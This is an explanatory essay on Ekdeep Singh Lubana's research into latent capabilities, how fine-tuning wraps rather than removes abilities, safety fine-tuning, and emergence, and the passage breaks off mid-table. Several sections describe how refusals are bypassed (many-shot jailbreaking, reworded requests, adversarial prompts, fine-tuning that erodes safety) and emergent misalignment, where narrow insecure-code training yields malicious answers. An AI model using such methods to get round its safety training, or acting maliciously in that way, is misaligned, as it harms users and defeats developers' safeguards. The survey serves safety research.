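# Ekdeep Singh Lubana on training, fine-tuning and emergence as safety questions

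## The difference between having an ability and showing it

Ekdeep Singh Lubana is a machine-learning researcher who studies how training shapes what neural networks can do, and why their abilities may differ from the ones people see them use. He took his doctorate at the University of Michigan in 2024, held a postdoctoral fellowship at Harvard, and now works at Goodfire, a start-up that tries to understand and control AI systems by examining their internals. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, supported some of his Harvard work. According to its biography of him, *Ekdeep Singh Lubana*, his doctoral research looked for points at which attempts to regulate AI risk can fail: models may suddenly acquire new capabilities, underspecified inputs may interfere with risk assessments, and fixes applied after training may leave a model's vulnerabilities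 in place.

Lubana doesn't seem to set out the whole view in any single text, so readers have to piece it together from research papers, a guest lecture, a seminar abstract and some short biographies. ML Anthology's list, *Lubana, Ekdeep Singh*, has 49 publications, nearly all with co-authors, so most of the claims should be attributed to "Lubana and co-authors".

A language model learns most of what it can do in pretraining, its first and very large training run. Developers then fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller dataset. According to *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks* (Jain, Kirk and colleagues, 2023), a paper Lubana co-led, the learning rate in fine-tuning (roughly, how far each step moves the network's weights) is often one to three orders of magnitude lower than in pretraining. Developers do much of the work of making a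 model refuse harmful requests during fine-tuning. To study what happens inside the network, researchers often use probes. A probe is a small classifier that tries to predict some fact, such as whether a passage is positive or negative in tone, from the network's activations, the numbers its layers compute on the way to an output. If the probe succeeds, the activations hold that information.

Lubana mostly studies these processes in small models. In a Stanford lecture in autumn 2025, available in Goodfire's *Stanford Guest Lectures*, he argued that people who ask how a language model works want different things from an explanation, and that these different aims define three levels of analysis. He also outlined a "model systems" approach rooted in neuroscience, where researchers often work out a mechanism in an animal simple enough to examine thoroughly before they look for it elsewhere. In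 machine learning, the equivalent is a small network trained on data whose every rule the researcher wrote. Jain and colleagues want this approach to produce concrete hypotheses that people can test on large models, but do not promise an accurate account of why large models succeed.

### Two definitions of a capability

Jain and colleagues split every input x into two parts: an identifier x_i, which picks out the capability the model should use, and the data x_d on which to use it. If the task is to count the letter "a" in a string, the instruction to count is the identifier and the string is the data. A capability C then corresponds to a function f_C from data to correct answers. A model M with L layers possesses C if, for every input x that carries C's identifier, there is some layer l ≤ L at which

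Read_l(M(x)) = f_C(x_d),

where Read_l is a linear readout, in effect a simple probe, of the activations at layer l. The model's final output does not enter into it. The domain does, and Jain and colleagues use an 8-bit adder to explain why. Such a circuit can add, but only numbers of up to 8 bits; larger ones overflow and give a wrong answer that looks perfectly well formed. Similarly, a model may identify sentiment in one language and fail in another. They call the definition idealised. Read strictly, it also allows the layer to differ from one input to the next, which is probably looser than they intended.

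*Emergence of Hidden Capabilities* (Park, Okawa and colleagues, 2024), on which Lubana is a senior author, defines capability by what a model can produce. The paper studies image generators and describes each image by a list of concepts, such as shape, size and colour. Images that share fixed values, such as all the blue circles, form a concept class. A model has the capability to alter a concept if, for any class it saw in training, it can produce images from a class that differs in that concept. For example, a model trained on blue circles can alter colour if it can draw red or green ones. The capability counts whether the researcher elicits it with a plain request, an odd prompt or a direct edit to the network's internal vectors.

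A network might carry the right answer in a middle layer and never act on it. It would then have the capability under the readout definition, but perhaps not under the production definition. The production definition has its own weakness, since a strong enough intervention might put an ability into a model instead of drawing one out. The definitions separate capability from behaviour, which is what a model outputs when someone prompts it in the ordinary way. A capability that ordinary prompts do not bring out is latent, and getting a model to show it is called elicitation.

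Park and colleagues borrow a similar pair of terms that cognitive scientists have long used. Competence means having an ability, and performance means using it in a concrete situation. Their example is a bilingual person who nearly always speaks one language and uses the other only when it is crucial. Anyone who listened to this person for a week would underrate their ability in the second language. Something similar happened with BIG-Bench, a large collection of test tasks for language models. Models did badly on several of the tasks, but their scores rose sharply when other researchers prompted them to write out their reasoning before answering.

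### Drawing a small blue circle

The idea of hidden capabilities comes from a small experiment. Park and colleagues generated 32-by-32-pixel pictures of circles that varied in colour (red or blue) and size (large or small), placed at random positions. They trained a diffusion model on large red, large blue and small red circles, with 2,048 images in each class, then tested whether it could generate small blue circles, which were not in the training data. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images until it can make a new image from pure noise. This one took a vector specifying the desired colour and size instead of a text prompt. A separate classifier judged whether each output had the right colour and size.

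How fast the model learns a concept depends on a quantity that Park and colleagues call concept signal. Let G be the process that turns a list of concept values z into an image. The signal of concept i is

σ_i = |∂G(z)/∂z_i|,

or how much the image changes when that one value changes slightly. The training loss is a squared error, so a concept that alters the image a lot accounts for a lot of the error, and the model gains more by getting it right. The researchers could turn the signal up or down at will. For a strong colour signal they contrasted a vivid red with a vivid blue, at RGB values of about (0.9, 0.1, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.1, 0.9). For a weak one they used two muddy shades, (0.6, 0.4, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.4, 0.6). They then counted the training steps the model needed to reach 80% accuracy on the unseen class. Stronger signals meant fewer steps, for colour and for size alike.

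Concept signal also sets the order of learning. Suppose size has the stronger signal. Asked for a small blue circle, the half-trained model draws a small red one, with the size right and the colour taken over from a class it has seen. If colour has the stronger signal, it draws a large blue circle instead. Park and colleagues call this concept memorisation. On a chart with colour along one axis and size along the other, the model's outputs head for the wrong corner and then, quite abruptly, turn towards the right one. A toy equation reproduces the path:

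d(t) = z̃ + (ẑ − z̃) / (1 + e^−(t − t̂)).

The target d(t) moves from the memorised class z̃ to the correct class ẑ around a time t̂, when the model learns the missing concept. The researcher has to supply t̂, so this describes the turn more than explains it.

According to the paper's contributions note, Lubana proposed the hypothesis that the sudden turn is when the model gains a hidden ability, and framed the project around competence and performance. On this hypothesis, the model has already separated colour from size at the turn, although its pictures are still wrong. To test this, his co-authors took copies of the model saved at different points in five training runs and tried three ways of getting them to produce small blue circles.

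One way was the ordinary prompt. Another, "overprompting", was to ask for a stronger blue than usual, for example (0.3, 0.3, 0.7) where the normal value was (0.4, 0.4, 0.6). The remaining method edited the model's internal representation h of the request, adding some of the direction for "blue" and subtracting some of the direction for "large":

h′ = h + α·h_blue − β·h_large.

Overprompting and the internal edit both worked consistently from about 6,000 training steps. Ordinary prompting reached nearly 100% accuracy only after about 8,000 steps, and in some runs it failed altogether.

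The edits probably didn't supply the ability themselves, because the same edits failed on earlier copies of the model. The comparison slightly favours the edits, since the researchers reported the best of five strengths of overprompting and tried sixteen combinations of α and β, but tried the ordinary prompt only once. However, they searched just as widely on copies from before step 6,000, and none of the edits worked.

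The main text describes the edit as an intervention in activation space, but the appendix shows that it changes the conditioning vector, the encoded request that the image-drawing network receives. So the hidden ability was in the drawing network, which could already combine "small" with "blue" when it got a clear instruction, but the encoding module was not yet giving it one. Park and colleagues checked this by putting the encoding module from the end of training into earlier copies of the model. In some runs small blue circles appeared at about the same point as with the other methods, but in others they did not, so the explanation holds for only part of the evidence.

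After the circles, the team repeated the experiment on CelebA, a dataset of photographs of celebrity faces with labelled attributes. They held one combination, women with hats, out of the training data and trained the model for two million steps. Ordinary prompts never produced the combination reliably, but internal edits did, with accuracy rising at around 500,000 steps. This result is more worrying for anyone who tests models by prompting them, because waiting longer within that training budget would not have helped. A companion test on smiling women gave a weaker result. The main text presents it as successful generalisation, but the appendix reports that the model, despite showing the same kind of turn, had not fully generalised by the end of training.

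Vague training labels make the gap wider. Image generators often struggle with requests such as "yellow strawberry" because captions rarely mention that a strawberry is red, so the models learn the colour as part of the fruit. Park and colleagues reproduced this by hiding the word "red" in half of their captions for red triangles and then asking for a blue triangle. With overprompting, the model reached 100% accuracy after about 1,000 steps. With ordinary prompts, three of five runs were still failing after 2,000. An evaluator who relied on ordinary prompts would have concluded that those three models could not draw a blue triangle, which gives some support to the biography's remark about underspecified inputs and risk assessment.

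### Prompts as evidence, steering as prior belief

*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2025), with Lubana as last author, offers an account of how prompts and internal edits are related in language models, given that both can bring out the same ability. In in-context learning, a user puts worked examples in the prompt and the model follows their pattern. Activation steering means adding a vector to the model's activations while it runs. Bigelow and colleagues compute this vector as the difference between the average activations on inputs that express some trait and the average on contrasting inputs.

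They treat both as ways of changing a belief. The word is technical here: it stands for the probability the model gives to a concept c, such as a certain persona, against its complement c′. By Bayes' rule, the log odds of c after seeing a prompt are the log prior odds plus a term for the evidence in the prompt. Examples add evidence. Steering shifts the prior, by the same amount whatever the prompt contains. The full model is

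log o(c|x) = a·m + b + γ·N^(1−α),

where N is the number of examples, m is the strength of steering, b is the starting log odds, and a, γ and α are fitted constants. The exponent makes each new example count for a little less than the one before. An S-shaped curve then converts log odds into probability.

Some invented numbers show how this behaves. Take b = −6, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, with no steering. After 4 examples the log odds are −4, and the model shows the persona about 2% of the time. After 36 examples it is at 50%, and after 100 it is at 98%. Now add steering worth 2 units of log odds. The halfway point drops from 36 examples to 16. In general it lies at

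N* = [−(a·m + b)/γ]^(1/(1−α)).

Bigelow and colleagues tested the theory on five sets of 1,000 yes-or-no questions about whether the model would say a given statement. Three sets covered psychopathy, Machiavellianism and narcissism, and two covered forms of moral nihilism. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a fairly small open model, up to 128 examples at various steering strengths, and ran further tests on two models of similar size from other developers. Predictions for steering strengths left out of the fitting correlated with the model's actual probabilities at 0.98. That figure somewhat overstates the support for the theory, because a flexible S-curve will fit most things that rise from near 0 to near 1. Their predictions of the halfway points, which had a correlation of 0.97, are better evidence.

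This is relevant to many-shot jailbreaking, in which a very long prompt full of examples of unwanted behaviour overcomes a model's safety training. On the belief account, safety training gives the unwanted persona low prior odds, but enough examples outweigh them. A tester who stopped well short of the halfway point would see almost no unwanted behaviour. Bigelow and colleagues suggest that predicting where behaviour will flip could become an important safety tool.

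The account assumes that a model has an ability and describes when the model shows it. The experiments deliberately use behaviours that a capable model could follow accurately but rarely shows. Very strong steering breaks the pattern, and steering had no clear effect on one small model, phi-4-mini-instruct. That could mean that the model lacked the concept, stored it in a non-linear form, or needed a better vector, and the experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations. The theory so far covers only two-way choices and one method of making vectors. In a seminar abstract, *Bayes-ed*, Lubana (2026) went further and described existing steering protocols as having "inherently incorrect assumptions", which he proposed to correct.

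### Information that a model holds and does not use

The obvious objection is that a probe is a separately trained classifier and may pick up information that the model itself never uses. If so, a successful readout shows that the answer is somewhere in the activations, but it is a stretch to call that an ability of the model. This objection applies directly to Jain and colleagues' readout definition.

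In *Located but Not Releasable*, Xun (2026) tested the problem unusually strictly, fixing every threshold and possible conclusion before collecting the data. The test used a language-model-style network of 25.7 million parameters that answers questions about cause and effect. Each question describes a small "world" through observations and asks what would happen to Y if someone set X to a given value. In some worlds, a confounding factor makes the correlation between X and Y misleading. On new worlds of this kind, the network answers according to the correlation, even though Xun's earlier work had found that the true causal structure could be linearly decoded from its activations.

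Xun first looked for where the causal information gets lost. Xun took activations from a counterpart case in which the network behaved correctly and transplanted them at the positions that hold the observational evidence. On average, this reproduced 89% of the change in behaviour caused by blanking out the evidence, so the causal answer could reach the output. But a transplant needs a counterpart that already behaves correctly, and in practice nobody would have one. The result also comes from a selected group, since only 48 of the 608 worlds Xun screened were eligible.

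The practical test was to add a steering direction computed from the problem alone. Xun measured the network's constant pull towards the correlational answer, which would ideally be zero, and set 0.08 as the highest value that would count as success. The pull was 0.382 without steering, 0.311 at half strength and 0.264 at full strength. With steering, the network still got the sign of the effect wrong in 21 of the 27 worlds where the effect was negative, compared with 25 without it. A detector meant to decide when to steer never fired in the 2,400 cases that needed it. Xun describes the steering result as a plateau. Two steering strengths are weak evidence for that, but the pull remained far above 0.08 at both.

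This network has the capability to reason about causes under the readout definition, if the earlier decoding result holds. Even that conclusion is a little uncertain, because when Xun trained classifiers to tell families of worlds apart, a linear one did much worse than a non-linear one. Under the production definition, the answer depends on whether a transplant counts as elicitation. There is a good case that it should not, since the transplanted activations may carry part of the solution.

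The 2024 interventions answer the objection for the case they cover. Besides reading "small" and "blue" off the activations, Park and colleagues changed the request and got pictures of small blue circles, which the network had to draw for itself. The same changes had failed earlier in training. These results are evidence that the network could use the information, but they don't extend to cases like Xun's. The circle-drawing network needed a clearer instruction, and the researchers knew in advance which directions stood for "blue" and "large". Xun's network had a clear question but went wrong while working on it, and a simple push along one direction did little.

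Lubana concedes part of the point in more recent work. According to the abstract of a paper on the ACL Anthology's page *Ekdeep Singh Lubana*, steering one feature often affects many concepts even in idealised settings, and correlational measures cannot establish whether steering will be selective. Xun's evidence comes from one tiny network and one family of steering methods, so it cannot show how often decodable information goes unused in larger models. Still, it makes a probe result alone a weak basis for crediting a model with a latent capability. Jain and colleagues therefore need evidence beyond their probes, and they have some, because they also cut out parts of fine-tuned networks and retrained them to see whether the old ability came back.

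## Why fine-tuning may leave old abilities in place

Lubana had already studied how little fine-tuning can change a network, using image classifiers that had learned a shortcut. In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022) added a tiny box to some of the images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories. The position of the box indicated the category. Networks trained on these images learned to rely on the box because it is easier to learn than the object. The researchers then fine-tuned these networks on 2,500 images without boxes.

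A typical fine-tuned network was right about 76% of the time on clean test images, which had no boxes, but it still followed the box when there was one. Accuracy fell to 24% when the box sat in a random place. When the researchers kept the box where it was and swapped the picture behind it, the network gave the answer that the box pointed to 83% of the time. These figures come from networks that had seen boxes on 60% of their original training images. With a smaller learning rate, the network followed the box 90% of the time.

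Lubana and colleagues explain this through the geometry of training. Each set of weights is a point in a very large space, and a straight line between two points θ₁ and θ₂ passes through

θ(t) = (1 − t)θ₁ + tθ₂, with t running from 0 to 1.

Two networks are linearly connected if the loss stays low all along the straight line between their weights. The paper conjectures that two networks with no such line between them, even after reordering their neurons, must rely on different features of the input. Ordinary fine-tuning tends to produce a network that is still linearly connected to the original, and in these experiments such networks usually kept relying on the old cue. The conjecture does not claim the converse, so a low-loss line does not prove that two networks work alike.

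The team used this idea to design a fine-tuning method that adds two terms to the training loss. One pushes the new weights to where no low-loss line connects them to the old ones, and the other makes the network represent images with and without boxes in the same way. The network then followed the box 9% of the time, about the rate of chance. The method worked less well on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred categories. In the hardest setting, the network still followed the cue 46% of the time. The method also needs examples of the misleading cue, so a developer has to know beforehand that the network relies on it.

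### Counting b's by counting a's

Jain and colleagues studied this question in language models in 2023. According to the paper's contributions note, Lubana conceived the project's direction and developed its hypotheses about the limits of fine-tuning, with input from Robert Kirk. The paper's main claim is that fine-tuning rarely alters a model's underlying capabilities and usually adds a small transformation, or "wrapper", on top of them.

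Suppose the pretrained model computes a function f, and fine-tuning adds a small function g. The fine-tuned model then computes g∘f, applying f to the input and g to the result. f is strongly relevant to the new task if g∘f is correct on every possible input for that task, and only weakly relevant if g∘f is correct on the fine-tuning data but not on the task as a whole.

The central example is a model that can count the a's in a string. The researchers fine-tune it to count b's, but in the fine-tuning data there is always exactly one more b than there are a's. The model therefore has an easy way out:

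f(x) = the number of a's in x, and g(n) = n + 1.

Adding 1 to the number of a's gives the right number of b's for "babcab", which has two a's and three b's. For "aacab", which has three a's and one b, it gives 4 instead of 1. Counting a's is weakly relevant to counting b's, and the fine-tuning data would not reveal the difference between the two.

The team ran one version of this on networks built with Tracr, a tool that turns a hand-written program into a transformer's weights, so they knew exactly what the network could do before fine-tuning. They then fine-tuned it at a medium learning rate on strings where the gap between the counts was always the same. Afterward, the network counted b's correctly in 98.3% of test strings with that gap and in 0.2% of strings without it. When a fifth of the fine-tuning strings broke the pattern, accuracy on strings without the gap rose to 97%, so the network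 learns the shortcut only when the data almost never contradict it.

### Looking for the old counter

The main experiments used a language model of about three million parameters that had learned to count from data. To make the old ability weakly relevant, the researchers had the model count almost only a's in pretraining, with b's making up 0.1% of the counting requests. They then fine-tuned it to count b's and checked in several ways whether the a-counter was still there.

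In their first test, the researchers ranked neurons by how much removing each one should reduce errors in counting a's, then set the top ones to zero. After fine-tuning at a small learning rate, removing just 5 to 15 neurons restored the old skill, and the new one declined. The researchers used the answers to the old task to choose the neurons, but deleting fifteen neurons seems unlikely to teach a network to count. In a Tracr network, deleting a single weight raised accuracy on the old task by more than 60%.

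Probes could also still read the number of a's from the fine-tuned model's middle layers. Their accuracy dropped noticeably only when the old ability was weakly relevant and the learning rate was the higher of the two tested. I would put less weight on the probes than on the pruning, given Xun's findings on information that a network holds but never uses.

The third method was reverse fine-tuning, which means training the fine-tuned model again on its original kind of data to see how quickly the old ability returns. The ability came back within 100 to 1,000 steps when it was strongly relevant, and in about 3,000 when it was weakly relevant. The baseline, a model that had first learned to count b's and then had to learn to count a's, needed 4,500. The gap is fairly modest in the weakly relevant case, where the wrapper claim matters most. However, the baseline needed the larger learning rate,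 while the fine-tuned model recovered the ability with the small one, so the step counts probably understate the fine-tuned model's advantage.

Two further tests come closer to safety training. In the first, the researchers trained the model to give wrong answers when asked to count a's, and the skill still returned about as quickly. The second is a simplified version of a jailbreak, in which rewording a request gets around a refusal. The researchers gave the model three symbols that all meant "count". Pretraining paired one symbol with every letter and the other two only with a's. After fine-tuning on b's with the first symbol, the model could no longer count a's when the request used that symbol, but it counted them perfectly when the request used either of the others. This result appeared only if b's had been common enough in pretraining.

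### Stories with a twist

Counting is a long way from ordinary language, so the team also pretrained 91-million-parameter models on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories with labelled features, and tried to remove the ability to write a plot twist. Filtering simply left twist stories out of the fine-tuning data. Randomisation also added the instruction "Twist" to stories that had none. Mix and match put that instruction on stories with foreshadowing instead. The control model had never seen a twist story in pretraining. The researchers then trained all the models on twist stories and used a classifier to measure how many of their outputs had a twist. These are the results for the larger fine-tuning learning rate:

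| Method | Before retraining | 30 steps | 300 steps | 3,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 44% | 81% | 81% | 82% |
| Filtering and randomisation | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
| Filtering and mix and match | 31% | 88% | 50% | 75% |
| Control | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

The fine-tuned models recover faster than the control learns, but the figures are less reliable than they look. The paper's appendix on these experiments gives no sample size. Nearly all the figures are multiples of a sixteenth, though, which suggests that each is based on about 16 stories. If so, one story changes a result by about six percentage points.

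The starting points differ too. According to the appendix, scores fell close to zero after fine-tuning, yet filtering alone left twists in 44% of stories. Only randomisation brought the model down to the control's 12%, which may itself be mostly classifier error. After 30 steps, comparing the randomised model with the control would come to nine stories against five, a difference that could easily be luck. The loss curves are better evidence. The fine-tuned models' loss on twist stories dropped within 30 to 300 steps to a level the control never reached.

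### What safety training adds

Unlike these experiments, *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (Jain, Lubana and colleagues, 2024) involved teaching a model to refuse. The researchers built an artificial language for this purpose. Each request combines a task with an object, because neither is dangerous alone. For example, "design a bomb" is unsafe, but "design a cycle" and "give the history of bombs" are harmless. The model had to carry out safe requests and answer unsafe ones with a special blank symbol.

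The study compared three training methods. Supervised safety fine-tuning trains the model on the preferred responses. Unlearning does the same and also trains the model to make the bad responses less likely. Direct preference optimisation trains the model to favour the preferred response over the bad one more strongly than the original model did.

All three made a small change to the weights that acted mainly on unsafe requests. If W is a layer's weight matrix before safety training and ΔW is the change, the layer turns an input a into

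Wa + ΔWa.

For safe requests, the second term was close to zero. For unsafe ones it was much larger, and it pointed in directions that the original layer could hardly produce. The activations therefore split into two clusters, most clearly in the deeper layers. To test whether ΔW causes refusals, the researchers added more or less of it. Adding more than the training had produced made the supervised model harder to jailbreak without hurting its performance on safe requests. Adversarial prompts work because their activations resemble those of safe requests, so ΔW has little effect on them.

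The team then compared the pretrained Llama-2 7B and Llama-3 8B with their chat versions on 500 safe and unsafe instructions in plain English, and found similar clusters. This evidence from real models is useful but less clean than the artificial experiment, because the chat versions had learned to follow instructions as well as to refuse, which may explain some of the separation.

The result fits the wrapper claim well, since the model can still carry out the request when the change doesn't take effect. It also refines the claim, because this wrapper's effect depends on what the request looks like, whereas the counting wrapper altered every answer.

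### Higher learning rates and longer training

The case for wrappers depends on fine-tuning with a learning rate that is not too large. In the box experiments, a large learning rate stopped the networks from relying on the box. But Lubana and colleagues warn that it is also likely to distort the useful features from pretraining, leaving a developer little better off than if they had trained from scratch. In the Tracr experiments, Jain and colleagues could not revive the a-counter after fine-tuning at their largest learning rate, ten times their medium one. Fine-tuning can therefore destroy an ability, but probably with side effects that most developers would not accept.

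Long training can also change which method a model uses, even if the data stay the same. In *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on sequences from a fixed set of Markov chains, random processes in which the next symbol depends only on the current one. A model can predict the next symbol by estimating the transition probabilities from its input sequence, which also works for new chains. It can also memorise the training chains and look for the best match, which is more accurate on those chains but worse on new ones. The researchers found that a weighted mixture of four such algorithms described a model's predictions almost perfectly.

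When trained on a moderately varied set of chains, the model first used the general method. After about 1,000 steps, memorisation slowly replaced this method because memorising gave a lower loss on the training data. The model got worse on new chains while still improving on the training chains.

This is evidence against the assumption that a model keeps using an ability once it has learned it, but weaker evidence that the ability disappears. The team could reconstruct the memorised chains from individual neurons only after memorisation took over, so a new mechanism had clearly appeared, but the old one had not necessarily gone. Reverse fine-tuning would be a natural way to test whether it had.

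### How much safety does ordinary fine-tuning destroy?

If refusal is a thin layer over intact abilities, further training might strip it off by accident. Jain and colleagues warned in 2023 that this could happen even when the new task has nothing to do with safety, and some later results seemed to confirm it. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024), researchers fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on harmless data. Within ten steps of training on a database-query task, the share of harmful prompts that got an unsafe response rose from 1.5% to 13.6%. On a conversation-summarising task, it rose to 22.1%. After more than 600 steps, the rates had reached only 14.9% and 25.5%.

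Such early damage might be largely avoidable and due to poor training choices, as Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*. David Krueger, the primary senior adviser on the wrapper paper, is one of the co-authors. They fine-tuned a Llama-2 chat model on harmless instructions and, by choosing better values for the learning rate, batch size and other settings, cut unsafe responses from 15.96% to 4.62% with similar performance on the task. Keeping a running average of the weights, which holds the model closer to its starting point, lowered the rate to about 2.7%.

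I think this objection hits the warning harder than the mechanism.

Gentle fine-tuning should leave refusal in place for the same reason that it leaves counting in place. But someone who wants to remove the refusals can choose other settings. Some loss of safety may also be unavoidable, even for developers who want to prevent it. *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) derives theoretical limits on how far two common safety-aware methods can preserve safety while improving a skill.

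Even when fine-tuning weakens refusals, the effects of safety training may survive. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration in LLMs Fine-Tuning* reports that fine-tuned models keep the shape of their loss landscape for harmful content, which suggests that safety behaviour moves to less influential parts of the weights. If so, refusal can become a latent capability.

All these percentages depend on how researchers count unsafe answers. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, note that most teams run an experiment once, with one group of settings, and that earlier studies disagree even on whether more passes through the data make a model more or less harmful. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, found a more basic fault. Fine-tuning a small Qwen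 model on multiple-choice science questions raised its apparent rate of harmful answers from 27% to 49%. But models trained this way often answered a dangerous request with a single letter, and the automated judge marked many of those replies as unsafe. The model had lost the ability to hold a conversation, which is a different problem from a loss of safety.

The measured effect of fine-tuning also depends on the test. A Llama model fine-tuned on school mathematics looked safer than the original on one set of harmful prompts and less safe on another. Kim and colleagues based their main figures on a search for stock refusal phrases, which would count even a meaningless reply as unsafe. Some of the damage they repaired may therefore have been meaningless replies rather than harmful ones. The counting experiments avoid this problem because every string has one correct answer.

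### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning on a narrow task sometimes changes a model's behaviour far beyond that task. For example, a model that learns to write insecure code without telling the user may start giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, and it is unclear whether it supports the wrapper claim.

On one reading, a small set of coding examples can't contain enough information to teach a model how a malicious character would talk about history or marriage, so the model must have learned that in pretraining, and fine-tuning only made it more likely to talk that way. The counting example suggests why the effect spreads to topics other than code. "Write insecure code" and "act maliciously" both fit the fine-tuning data, just as "count the b's" and "count the a's and add one" did, and the model may learn whichever rule is easier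 to build from abilities it already has.

Emergent misalignment shows that fine-tuning can have broad effects on a model's behaviour, even though Jain and colleagues describe the changes it makes as small and localised. If a few thousand examples can alter how a model treats almost any request, it is not very reassuring that most of its weights have barely moved.

The wrapper claim is about how much of the old mechanisms survives fine-tuning, while emergent misalignment mostly shows how widely a change in their use can spread. If reverse fine-tuning took as long to restore a misaligned model's earlier good behaviour as teaching it from scratch would, that would be direct evidence against the claim. A quick return would support the claim, but it would also mean that a small, reversible change is enough to make a model misbehave almost everywhere.

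## How the structure of training data makes abilities appear

If fine-tuning mostly reuses abilities from pretraining, it matters how pretraining produces them. Some abilities seem to appear suddenly, which researchers call emergence (the word has little to do with emergent misalignment). Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, give the example of three-digit addition. A model with 6 billion parameters got 1% of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%.

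Sudden jumps in ability are a problem for regulators. In *A Percolation Model of Emergence*, Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2025) point out that risk-based rules assume someone can predict what a system will be able to do. They trace these jumps to regularities, or general patterns, in the process that generates the training data.

### Three conditions for emergence

On their definition, a capability is emergent along some axis of scale, such as data, compute or model size, if it meets three conditions:

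- Performance on a task that needs the capability improves discontinuously.
- Several tasks show such an improvement at the same time.
- The model learns a regularity in the data-generating process, and the sudden progress correlates directly with learning it.

The last condition comes from physics, where an order parameter is a quantity that tracks how a regularity forms in a system. For example, density jumps when a gas condenses into a liquid, and a measure of how neatly neighbouring particles line up distinguishes a liquid from a crystal. Lubana and colleagues want an equivalent for neural networks, to test whether a model has learned a regularity itself, separate from the tasks that the regularity helps with. For a language, the share of the model's outputs that are grammatical would work.

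They deliberately leave the word "regularity" informal. This makes the last condition rather easy to meet after the fact, because a researcher who sees several scores jump together can nearly always name something the tasks have in common. Choosing an order parameter before training would make the test much stricter.

### An artificial language

The team built an artificial language with two known regularities: a grammar, which assembles sentences from parts of speech, and "type constraints", which are rules about which properties fit which entities. In English, for example, a man can walk to a building, but a telephone can't. The artificial language has 900 entities and 18,000 properties, split equally into ten classes, and each entity appears with only a random 15% of its class's properties.

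A small GPT-style network was trained on a fresh batch of sentences at every step, so it could hardly have memorised whole sentences. In 80% of the data, the task was to write any valid sentence. The rest was split equally between unscrambling a shuffled sentence and writing a sentence that contained given words.

The network learned the grammar first, within about 100 steps. Its word-by-word accuracy at unscrambling then began to rise, but it was still bad at both narrower tasks. At about 1,000 steps, just as its grammar first peaked, it went from almost never combining subjects, verbs and objects correctly to always doing so. Scores on both narrower tasks jumped shortly afterwards. In unscrambling, the gain came from sentences that don't require knowing which descriptions fit which entity.

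The network took much longer to learn descriptions. Until about 10,000 steps, it matched entities with descriptive properties only slightly more often than the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes. Its score then rose in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps, reaching 30–35%. Memorising the pairs in the data would have given about 15%, or 20% at best, so the network must have inferred some pairs that were not in the data.

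The first two stages fit the definition well. The third is more a change in slope than a jump, and it leaves the network wrong about two times in three. But the researchers also tested whether the regularity and the task were linked by more than timing. When they added more descriptive properties to the language, the network took longer to learn descriptions and to unscramble descriptive sentences, but it learned the grammar and the verb rules as quickly as before. This is good evidence that progress on the task was limited by how quickly the network learned the regularity.

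### When links join up

Lubana and colleagues explain the third stage using percolation, the study of when scattered links join into one large network. Here, the network links an entity to a property whenever the model has been trained on the two together. If the model has been trained on text saying that women eat, that students eat and that students jump, a path connects "women" to "jump", and the model could infer that women jump without having been trained on that fact. When there are few links, the entities and properties form many small, separate clusters, and the model can't make inferences from one cluster to another.

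Let there be N entities and M properties in a class, with each possible link present with probability p. An entity then has about pM links, and each property that it reaches leads on to about pN other entities. Going out to the properties and back therefore multiplies the number of entities by

pM × pN = p²NM.

The chain soon dies out below 1, but above 1 it can spread through a large part of the class. The threshold is p = 1/√(NM), which corresponds to √(NM) links. One class in this language has N = 90 and M = 1,800, so its threshold is p ≈ 0.0025, or about 400 links out of 162,000 possible pairs.

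With the number of entities fixed, the theory predicts that the number of steps before the transition is proportional to √M, where M is the number of properties. Four times as many properties should therefore double the number of steps. The measured transitions fit this prediction for descriptions in freely written sentences. For unscrambling, they scaled with M to the power 1.5, so four times as many properties would require eight times as many steps. The researchers do not explain that exponent.

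The absolute timing is also hard to reconcile with the theory. With just one descriptive sentence per step, the network would have seen about 1,000 pairs from each class by step 10,000, and every step used a whole batch. It must therefore have passed 400 pairs per class long before its score began to climb. Perhaps it has to see a pair many times before the link counts. The theory currently predicts how far the transition moves when the data change, which is useful, but not when the transition will happen.

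*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep-learning theory, already presents a broader version of the idea, in which a capability appears if and only if a graph of learned regularities percolates. The experiment supports a much narrower claim, since it covers one kind of constraint in one invented language, and the nodes of its graph are entities and properties, not regularities.

### Why size helps with rare tasks

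The percolation experiment varied the data, whereas in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), with Lubana as last author, ask what a larger network adds. They start from scaling laws, the formulas that relate a model's loss to its size and its amount of data. According to these laws, a small model's loss levels off at a floor set by its size, however much data it gets, while a large enough model drops below that floor with finite data. The larger model should therefore learn some part of the data that the smaller one doesn't.

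To find out which part, they trained small networks on a mixture of regression tasks that all had to share one hidden layer of width N. Each task depends on certain features, which are directions in the input. If task k makes up a share π_k of the data and its j-th feature has strength λ_kj, the feature's utility is

u_kj = π_k × λ_kj.

Huang and colleagues prove that the best network of width N keeps the N features with the highest utility. A feature's strength works much like concept signal did for the coloured circles, but its frequency also matters.

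For example, take a common task with frequency 0.99 and feature strengths of 1/j², and a rare task with frequency 0.01 and a single feature of strength 1. The ranking runs as follows:

| Rank | Feature | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Common task, feature 1 | 0.99 |
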